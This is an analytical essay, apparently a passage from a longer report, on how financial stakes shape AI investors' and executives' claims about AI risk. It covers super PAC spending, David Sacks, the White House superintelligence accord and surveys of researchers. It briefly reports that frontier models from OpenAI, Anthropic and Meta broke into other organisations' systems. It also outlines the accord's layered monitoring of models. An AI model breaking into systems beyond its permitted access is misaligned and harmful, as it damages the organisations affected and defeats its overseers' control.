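On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI was starting to automate AI research, and that no company or country could realistically slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary.

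Willison counted 1,324 signers by 2 August. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) had saved the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Slightly more than half came from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all signed the open-weights letter. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About a quarter of the signers withheld their names.

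Two of the signatories had been wary of AI regulation in 2024. Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, now worked for OpenAI. Dawn Song, who had co-written the academics' call for evidence-based policy, was a vice president at Meta. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since the statement is a request for research into tools, not for a law like SB 1047. But both had gained a financial interest in fast AI development since 2024, and the statement they signed could eventually slow it down.

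Many of the signers probably own shares in their employers, so their request seems to go against their financial interests, though only slightly, because developing tools costs the companies very little. A slowdown that applied to everyone might even benefit a company that was already ahead, as Anthropic was. Anthropic employees also risked little by signing, since their chief executive signed too. The signatures from Meta are more telling, because Zuckerberg was about to publish a letter complaining that AI developers talked too much about doom.

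The companies' letter and the employees' statement are compatible, because a person can want open models for everyday work and also a way to slow down the most advanced research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually a supporter of rapid progress, came close to that position after the Hugging Face attack. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. The attack had provided new evidence about AI risk, while OpenAI's business was unchanged that week.

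Most proposals for pacing AI rely on tracking large collections of chips, because chips are much easier to count than algorithms. Slower training would mean fewer chip sales, so Nvidia would have a more direct stake in the employees' request than in any ban on Chinese models.

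## Investors as campaign donors and government officials

Some investors and executives who oppose AI rules also donate to election campaigns, and a few have taken government jobs. A donation costs money, so it is better evidence than a podcast remark of which policies someone wants. It is weaker evidence of what they believe about AI risk, because people can want light regulation for many reasons.

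### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and non-profit groups, in August 2025. The network said at the time that it had amassed $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) lists the investor Ron Conway, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity among its other backers. Meta announced a separate super PAC for California the same week that Leading the Future launched.

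Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Gage runs an advocacy group, the Higher Ground Institute, but took the figure from federal filings.

The founders of Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. As *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method, an industry builds a very large fund, spends some of it to punish candidates who want to regulate the industry, and gives some to friendly candidates in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people who run Leading the Future, had been Fairshake's spokesman.

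The network wants one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future says it supports regulation but believes Congress should take the lead.

The argument for national rules does not itself dismiss AI risk. Someone who thought AI was extremely dangerous could also prefer them to state rules, since a model trained in California can do harm in Ohio. But the strength of the argument depends on the national law that would replace the state ones. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws when Congress had no strong federal law to put in their place. The White House has since proposed a framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's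 database summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted the framework.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

The network spent the most against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

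Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

Bores then ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would effectively decide the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to Stan. That is over twice the largest fine in the law he wrote, so the donors can't have been worried mainly about fines. They had more to fear from other legislators copying the law or from Bores writing a federal one.

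Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support Bores. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, reported that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged a further $3.5 million. Sledge put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, slightly less than the total of Stan's figures. The counts vary by date and by which allied groups they include, but all show that Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future.

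He lost anyway, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so although Leading the Future kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress, the seat may still go to another.

Bores had warned that the spending would deter other politicians from regulating AI. Fairshake's method depends on that kind of fear, but its effects are hard to measure because legislators who drop a bill rarely say why. The attacks also made Bores nationally known, which helped him attract nearly twice as much money as his opponents spent.

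### What the advertisements argued

Leading the Future's early statements about Bores did address his law, the RAISE Act. The network called it part of a patchwork of state rules that would slow American companies and help China win the race to develop AI. That objection does not address whether a frontier model could cause the catastrophes the law was meant to prevent.

The network's best-known advertisements against Bores linked him to deportations because he had worked for Palantir, whose software the federal immigration agency uses. Brown and colleagues write that he left the company, citing concerns about its immigration work. The attack was odd for this network, since one of its donors, Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir.

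Campaigns choose the message they think will move voters, and in a Manhattan Democratic primary that is more likely to be deportation than computing thresholds. The choice of subject therefore doesn't show that the donors lacked confidence in their views on AI. But much of the money was not spent on arguing publicly about AI risk. A voter who saw only those advertisements would not have learned what the RAISE Act required or why anyone objected to it.

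The donors may also have had little to gain by raising the subject. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns to limit corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In November, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

### The November elections

Stan cited a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Gage used a tracker from Transformer, which counted $72.3 million. Of that, groups that favour regulation, the side that warns of danger, spent $44.4 million (about 61%), and groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million.

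That side is less united than the total suggests. It includes Public First, but also groups with money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Gage describes the latter as worrying more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. The other side's $27.9 million covers only reported spending for or against federal candidates, so it omits much of that side's political activity. In September 2026 Moore reported that a non-profit backed by Andreessen and Brockman said it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres.

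Leading the Future became more cautious after the New York primary. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats where its candidate was almost certain to win. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on safe seats rewards friends at little cost and improves a committee's win record. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

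The table shows the general-election results that Gage lists for the two AI networks, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Candidate's party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Democratic | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | None |
| Leading the Future | Republican | None | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
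| Public First | Democratic | Scott Wiener (California), Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) | None |
| Public First | Republican | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of the money does. The race between Moskowitz and Singer was the only one in the table in which the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's candidate won.

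The network spent the most on Graham, who was running for the Senate, with a total of $4.8 million, according to Stan. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Wiener, the author of SB 1047, will now be able to write federal AI law, as Bores had hoped to.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million and said it would stay for the 2028 elections.

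### Brockman's donations and OpenAI's warnings

Andreessen has long denied the largest AI risks. In a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He also pays for campaigns against AI rules.

Brockman's donation is harder to reconcile with what he has written. In May 2023 he, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay "Governance of superintelligence". They wrote that "given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive", and proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI systems and require audits. They wanted to exempt less capable models, as the RAISE Act does. The final version of the act requires much less than they proposed.

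He may have changed his mind since then, although OpenAI still warns of severe risks. He may also think, as OpenAI said about SB 1047, that the federal government should make such rules. That would explain opposition to the RAISE Act better than opposition to Bores, who was trying to leave the state legislature for Congress. If Leading the Future had objected only to state laws, Bores's move to Washington would have solved the problem, so the network must also have disliked the federal law he was likely to support.

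A more generous explanation is that Brockman still takes the danger seriously and thinks the safest course is for a careful American company to build the technology first. Someone who believed this could sincerely oppose any rule that slowed American companies. But the belief also suits his interests as OpenAI's president, so it could easily be the product of motivated reasoning.

Whatever the explanation, two men gave the same sum to the same committee, although one had warned of extinction and the other had called that warning a category error. Both had a great deal of money in companies that might lose from strict rules, so in this case financial interest predicts the donations better than stated belief does.

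A large shareholder could even treat a donation as an investment. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose that a donor owns 1% of a company worth that much, and that a gift has a 10% chance of bringing about a law that raises the company's value by 2%. The expected gain is

0.10 × 0.02 × $14 billion = $28 million

which is slightly more than a $25 million gift. The 1%, 10% and 2% are invented, and a single gift rarely decides a law. But the sum shows why a donation that looks enormous to a voter is weak evidence of strong conviction in someone with a very large holding.

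Other donors fit the pattern less well. Gage lists OpenAI employees among the donors to Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First. Many of them probably own shares in OpenAI, yet they gave to the side that the company's president was spending money to defeat. Their holdings are presumably far smaller than his, so acting on their beliefs put less of their money at risk, but financial interest alone would not have led them to give.

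Anthropic's donations could reflect either concern about AI or commercial interest. The company says that AI could be catastrophic, but it also has less to lose from a safety law than rivals that take fewer precautions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic has given $40 million to an associated non-profit group, according to Gage. Sledge reported that the company stipulated that its money must not be spent on elections. However, a group that receives millions for education and lobbying can use other donors' money for campaigns.

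### David Sacks

David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, held a fundraiser for Donald Trump in San Francisco in June 2024. That December, Trump chose him as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a part-time position that let him stay at his firm.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His official filings classified hundreds of them as software or hardware businesses. The number of AI holdings suggests that he would gain more from rules that help the whole industry, such as light regulation, than from a favour to one company in which he has a small stake. It does not show how much the holdings are worth, because most venture investments return little and a few return a lot.

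American law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver. White House lawyers gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, after he had sold some of his holdings. A waiver means the official's employer does not think the remaining interests are large enough to affect the work. The waivers made Sacks's work legal, but they came from the same White House that had chosen him as an adviser.

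Sacks called the newspaper's article a "nothing burger" and said that each time he disproved an accusation, its reporters replaced it with another. His lawyers complained to the paper, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that public service had cost him money. The sales give his side some support, since a person who only wanted to get richer could have stayed out of government and kept everything. But they do not settle whether his remaining stakes influenced his judgement, and the list of holdings does not show that he shaped any particular policy to benefit his investments. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering AI policy "to the benefit of industry", but the group campaigns against corporate influence in government and is a party to the dispute.

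In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models were performing at similar levels and companies kept overtaking one another.

This was a fair description of the market that summer, and it was evidence against predictions that one company would have pulled ahead by then. But one year's results cannot disprove a prediction that gave no date, and a sudden take-off is only one of the dangers people worry about. Less than a year later, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies warned that AI was starting to automate AI research, the first step in the scenario Sacks had declared wrong.

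In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was inferring the company's motives from its commercial interest, and he rejected the same kind of inference a month later when The New York Times applied it to him. In both cases the commercial interest is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't prove the motive.

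Sacks gave up the adviser's post in March 2026 and became co-chair of a council that advises the president on science and technology but cannot make policy. *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (White House, 2026) lists Andreessen, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among its first members. Journalists still described Sacks as Trump's AI adviser in September, when he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He also argued that making the technology safe was up to its developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

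He spoke after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. He could be right to call the reaction a panic if people were exaggerating what those incidents meant. It is harder to use that as an argument for leaving safety to developers, because they were in charge of the tests that went wrong.

### A government that intervened after all

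In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz cited Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI as a reason for backing him. Trump repealed the order on his first day in office. Horowitz compared regulating AI in advance to banning cars because somebody might one day build one that drives at 500 miles an hour. He added that "nobody has built anything anywhere that's on the way to sentience".

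The comparison exaggerates what most lawmakers had proposed. Biden's order required some companies to report to the government, which is closer to registering a car than to banning it. Sentience, the ability to have feelings, is also irrelevant, because a program can break into a bank's computer systems without it. Trump was less dismissive. By Horowitz's account, he told the two investors that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win because otherwise China would.

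Masnick argues that the investors' real motive was access. They complained at length on their own podcast that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and were delighted that Trump had dinner with them and then changed his platform. Masnick is a fierce critic of both investors and reads their remarks uncharitably. Access is also commercially valuable, because a firm with investments in many regulated industries can use it to try to influence whichever rule comes up next.

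For a time, the donations seemed to bring influence. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, joined the White House and shaped Trump's AI action plan. In December 2025, Trump signed an order intended to undermine state AI laws. Johnston attributes the order partly to pressure from a16z.

Then the administration began to intervene. In June 2026 it used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline for nearly three weeks. SB 1047 would not have allowed a measure this strong unless a model had caused harm or was about to. Krishnan left at the end of that month to start an AI policy institution (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, coordinated the departments responsible for AI for eight months until she left the post, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.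 Investors had helped elect the president, and he still listened to them, but they did not control his government's actions once the models became a security problem.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Brockman for OpenAI, along with the heads of Anthropic, Google and xAI.

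Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
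3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though it mentions possible future laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the event to praise the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

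By signing, Zuckerberg and Huang accepted that frontier models need checks for biological and chemical dangers. Eight weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had complained that AI developers talked too much about doom, and in April Huang had called it a disservice to scare people about AI. Now Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned," and Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Both could say this without having changed their minds about catastrophe, since a company needs its customers' trust even when the danger is small.

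The summer's break-ins, which involved Meta's model, may have persuaded them to sign. But signing also suited them, because a voluntary promise is less burdensome than a law and gives Congress a reason to wait. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Much of what the six companies promised resembles what SB 1047 would have required in 2024: tests for dangerous abilities, written reports and outside audits. Meta and OpenAI opposed that bill but accepted similar precautions two years later, when no attorney general could sue them for neglecting them. This suggests that enforcement was a large part of their objection. The accord also leaves out the duties that worried open-weights developers most, such as preventing harm from modified copies, so Meta had less reason to resist it.

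On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee in the fourth layer is meant to catch such failures, but that depends on its members being willing to overrule the executives.

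## What the cases share, and what larger samples show

The table applies the same five questions to all six cases.

| Case | Claim | Stake | True or well argued at the time? | Which came first, the view or the stake? | Support from people without the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z on black boxes | The AI industry had solved the problem | Investments in open-source AI developers | False | Stake | None known among interpretability researchers |
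| Campaign against SB 1047 | The bill would burden most AI startups and bring almost no benefit | Startups that build on other companies' models | Wrong about most startups, right about some defects in the text | Stake | Some for opposing the bill, little for the claim of no benefit |
| Calls for more evidence | Nobody had shown that AI adds new kinds of danger | a16z's AI investments | Reasonable about forecasts, weak as a case against reporting rules | Unclear | Some, though often with different policies in mind |
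| Meta and Mistral | Open models are safer, and fears of AI taking over are absurd | Advertising and AI sales at Meta, shares in Mistral | Mixed | Meta's release policy moved with its business, LeCun's views did not | Some, especially on concentrated power |
| Nvidia | China has enough computing power already, so chip exports add little danger | Sales to China | Partly right, but more chips still help | Stake | Some for limited sales |
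| Donors and officials | State rules would help China, and the "doomers" were wrong | Shares in AI companies | National rules are defensible, Sacks's conclusion was premature | Mostly stake, but Brockman warned of extinction before he paid for campaigns against AI rules | Unclear |

Everyone in the table stood to gain from light regulation. Critics focused on these cases partly for that reason, so the pattern is not a finding.

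The speakers differed more in what they said. Only a16z, in its claim about black boxes, plainly misstated the state of a science. More often, a speaker drew too strong a conclusion from a defensible point about costs or marginal risk. Casado, for example, went from a few failed forecasts to "tremendously safe".

Most of the mistakes helped the person who made them. Money cannot fully explain this, since Wiener also described SB 1047 as milder than it was, and he was defending the bill rather than an investment.

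Asking whether the speakers held their views before they had a stake was the least informative, because some of them, such as Huang and Mensch, left no record of their earlier views. Comparing their views with those of outsiders was more useful. Outsiders supported several of the speakers' policies and shared some of their doubts, but seldom backed their most far-reaching factual claims.

Six cases chosen for their notoriety can't show how common any of this is. A few researchers have studied larger groups.

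### Evidence in comments to American regulators

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and they collect these comments in a file called a docket. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington examined 40 dockets about AI from ten federal agencies in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They wanted to know whether businesses overwhelm regulators with technical material, a danger known as information capture.

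They gathered 13,698 comments and dropped those shorter than two pages, as well as copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. An AI model picked out the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against documents they had labelled by hand. Their statistical model allowed for the length of each comment and for differences between organisations and dockets. Its main result amounts to

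expected citations = 4.0 × r × (L / L₀)¹·²⁶

where L is the length of the comment, L₀ is a typical length, and r depends on who wrote it. For businesses r is 1. It is 1.67 for trade associations, 2.15 for government bodies, 2.32 for civil society groups and 2.40 for universities, but only 0.62 for individuals. A business comment of typical length therefore cites about four sources and a university comment of the same length nearly ten. A business would have to write about twice as much to cite as many.

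Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that businesses leave some of the legal argument to their associations. The figures for businesses therefore understate the evidence industry as a whole submits.

Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone are probably not how companies capture regulators, since businesses supplied less documented evidence than most other organisations. They noted that industry has large advantages in lobbying, media coverage and congressional testimony, which they did not measure. They also cited Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules and found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

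They were harsher about the low numbers for business. They thought its sparse citations conflicted with industry's frequent calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls might be a delaying tactic. Casado's unsourced claim to the Senate about black boxes fits that criticism. But the business category covers companies of every kind, and the ones that cited little may not be the ones that demanded evidence. A company can also describe its own tests or costs without citing anything, and an agency may find that more useful than links to news articles.

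The results on self-citation are less damaging to business than Tran and colleagues suggest. They write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but by their count, 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. However, 64% of the work that businesses cited from their own staff had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

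This study measures how organisations argue in a formal kind of lobbying. It doesn't record whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, or whether they thought the risk was small. An earlier study by Hemmerich and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues mention, compared the two sides of a dispute over federal tobacco rules. It found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that had not passed peer review or had conflicts of interest. A similar comparison for AI would be more informative about dismissive claims than citation counts are.

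### Submissions on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and it later published 10,068 replies. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used an AI model to sort the rest. The model gave each reply up to two of six labels describing its outlook, such as "accelerationist" for people who stress speed and deregulation, or "safety advocate" for those who put catastrophic risks first. In a trial, about 85% of these labels matched those from a second model.

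Venture firms were the most deregulatory group. True Ventures called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". OpenAI, Meta and Amazon also stressed speed. Microsoft and IBM wrote more about trust and documentation but preferred voluntary standards. Anthropic was the clearest exception, asking the government to require tests of powerful models if evidence emerged that they threatened national security. Carvão and colleagues concluded that the industry was "not a monolith", as its split over SB 1047 had already suggested.

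The finding about venture capital comes from only four submissions, by a16z, True Ventures, the General Catalyst Institute and the NVCA, and these were not identical. The General Catalyst Institute wanted national rules to replace state laws, but also more public investment in training and research. Carvão is a former IBM executive who now invests in startups, and Yashiro has worked in venture capital. Carvão's past at IBM might have made them kinder to the company, but their investing backgrounds make the finding about venture firms more credible.

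The comparison between industry and "civil society" is harder to interpret because the automated count placed all trade associations in civil society, along with thousands of private individuals. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a separate analysis by a think tank that works on technology policy, found that individuals sent about 93% of the replies and that about 95% of those concerned copyright. The contrast in the full sample is therefore largely between companies and people who object to AI training on creative work, and is weak evidence of who fears a catastrophe.

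IFP also identified 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. The developers of frontier models tended to write about infrastructure and deregulation and to avoid "evidence of risks", which accounted for 605 of the recommendations. The companies with the best information about frontier models therefore gave the government comparatively little advice on how to collect more, although avoiding the subject does not amount to denying a danger.

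Both analyses measure public positions, which the audience probably affected. The White House had asked for advice under an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, so a company that wanted to be heard had good reason to write about those themes. OpenAI warned of "layers of laws and bureaucracy" less than two years after its leaders had proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence. Tran and colleagues downloaded comments from the government site that hosts the submissions, so they probably counted many of the same ones. The two studies are therefore not fully independent.

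Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, found that individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments in an earlier consultation on open-weights models, while firms sent only 30. The 81 anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI, the position that a16z and Meta were promoting. This is some evidence that the position appeals to people with no financial stake in it, although nobody can check anonymous commenters' finances.

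### What researchers and executives believe

Surveys come closer to measuring belief, since a respondent has less to gain from an answer than a company has from a submission to the White House. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for five dismissive statements. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

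| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

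People in industry were more dismissive than academics on two of the five statements and less dismissive on the other three. If a commercial stake made people dismiss AI risk in general, people in industry should have been more dismissive on all five.

The differences between industry and academia are also too small to mean much. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people better than 111, perhaps because some respondents did not state their job. That would make about 57 academics and 14 people in industry. Answers to the statement that the risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is roughly

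1.19 × √(1/57 + 1/14) ≈ 0.35

The observed difference was 0.30, which chance could easily produce. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else was much larger. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, where Field was working, and people usually enter safety research because they are already worried.

Interviews with better-known researchers are evidence against a simple theory of financial interest. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. Krueger also co-wrote the critique of calls for more evidence, so he is not a neutral observer. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Everyone at a frontier company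 had thought about such automation and reported regular discussions of it at work, while the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

One interviewee, a former company researcher, thought that people inside the laboratories took rapid progress seriously because they had seen it at first hand. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their products will soon do. Academics have incentives too. One participant said that raising scenarios of rapid progress at a university could cost a researcher funding, and another said that colleagues might think the researcher "a bit of a crackpot".

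Chief executives outside the AI industry are also divided. CNN reported that in a survey of 119 of them at a Yale summit in June 2023, 8% said AI could destroy humanity within five years, another 34% said within ten, and 58% said it could never happen. Most ran companies that buy AI, and they were asked whether this could happen, not how likely it was. Still, the survey shows that business leaders with broadly similar interests can disagree completely.

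### People who do not fit the pattern

Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder who helped fund Leading the Future, also owns a small stake in Anthropic. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he said that what Anthropic and OpenAI were "pushing right now is very dangerous", arguing that regulation could leave a few companies in control of AI policy. He also said he was proud to have invested in Anthropic (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*).

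If Lonsdale is right that the rules would entrench Anthropic, they would make his shares in it more valuable, so he seems to be arguing against his interest as a shareholder. But he also runs a venture firm, 8VC, and has backed defence companies such as Anduril. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict rules would raise the value of a $5 million stake in Anthropic by 10% and lower the value of $200 million in other holdings by 2%. He would gain $500,000 and lose $4 million. His Anthropic stake alone is therefore weak evidence of his overall interest. He also did not dismiss the risk outright, telling the audience that "safety is a real thing".

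Vinod Khosla departs from the usual view among venture capitalists by warning about the dangers of open models. In March 2024, during a public argument with Andreessen, he asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project. He was mainly worried about China, but his position also fits his best-known AI investment. His firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, and restrictions on open models would protect OpenAI from cheap competition.

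The executives who build frontier models fit the simple theory worst. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk own large shares of the AI companies they lead. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he runs the company. Brock reported that in September 2026 all three warned of existential risks and called for leading companies to slow development of their most advanced models. A year earlier, Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

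Critics often ask why anyone who believes this would keep building AI. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of disaster is 25% if their company stays in the race and 27% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. Staying is then the safer choice, even though the danger remains enormous. The argument is coherent, but it is very convenient for the executive, who has to estimate how much more careful their company is than its rivals.

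A company also risks less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, because its customers would have no faster competitor to switch to. A general slowdown may even keep the leading company ahead. Lonsdale's suspicion is therefore reasonable, but it needs evidence beyond the call itself. An executive who sincerely feared a disaster would also call for everyone to slow down, since one company that stopped would not stop the others.

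### Selection and the direction of cause

People who respond to a survey or attend a debate about AI risk may not resemble those who don't. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on a similar question, which a Harvard audience answered before an event on the subject. The wording differed slightly and AI had improved in the meantime, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend. Researchers who dismiss the subject may also be less likely to take part in studies of it. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, and only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview.

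Selection also affects who takes which job. The difference that a survey finds between two professions is

observed gap = effect of the stake + gap that already existed

Suppose that AI companies hire researchers who put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%, while those who stay at universities put it at 10%. After some years of owning shares, the company researchers lower their estimate to 20%. Working for an AI company has made them less worried, but a survey would find them twice as worried as the academics and could be misread as showing the opposite effect. The participants who told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to join frontier companies were describing this kind of selection.

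A comparison by employer cannot separate the effect of owning shares from the other effects of working at a frontier company. Staff there see models before the public does, so their views may change because they have better evidence. They also spend their days with colleagues who discuss these risks openly.

Field found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as the argument Russell made to LeCun about switching machines off. They may have been less worried because they didn't know the arguments. The reverse is also possible, since people who already think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Some may also have heard the arguments in different terms.

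None of these surveys sampled venture investors, who made most of the dismissive claims in the six cases. The evidence on investors as a group comes from their statements to governments, where they have the most to gain from speaking strategically.

A better study would question the same people privately before and after they acquired a stake or gave one up, and compare their answers with what they said in public. Field and colleagues interviewed four former employees of frontier companies, who had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was. Four people are too few for a comparison, though, and some researchers leave a company because they have already changed their minds.

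## How much an interested party's denial should count

Until somebody runs such a study, listeners have to judge an investor's denial without knowing how far the investor's stake shaped it. They can judge it better if they separate testimony from argument. "I know this industry, and the danger is negligible" is testimony, and its value depends on the speaker's knowledge and honesty. But if the investor argues that "this bill covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train," anyone can check that by reading the bill, regardless of who said it.

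### The genetic fallacy

Calling a claim false only because of its origin is what philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a closely related mistake, the circumstantial *ad hominem*, in which a critic rejects a position because it suits the person who holds it. In its example, industrialists find in their own studies that their factories' pollution is within the law, and those studies may be sound even though they are self-serving.

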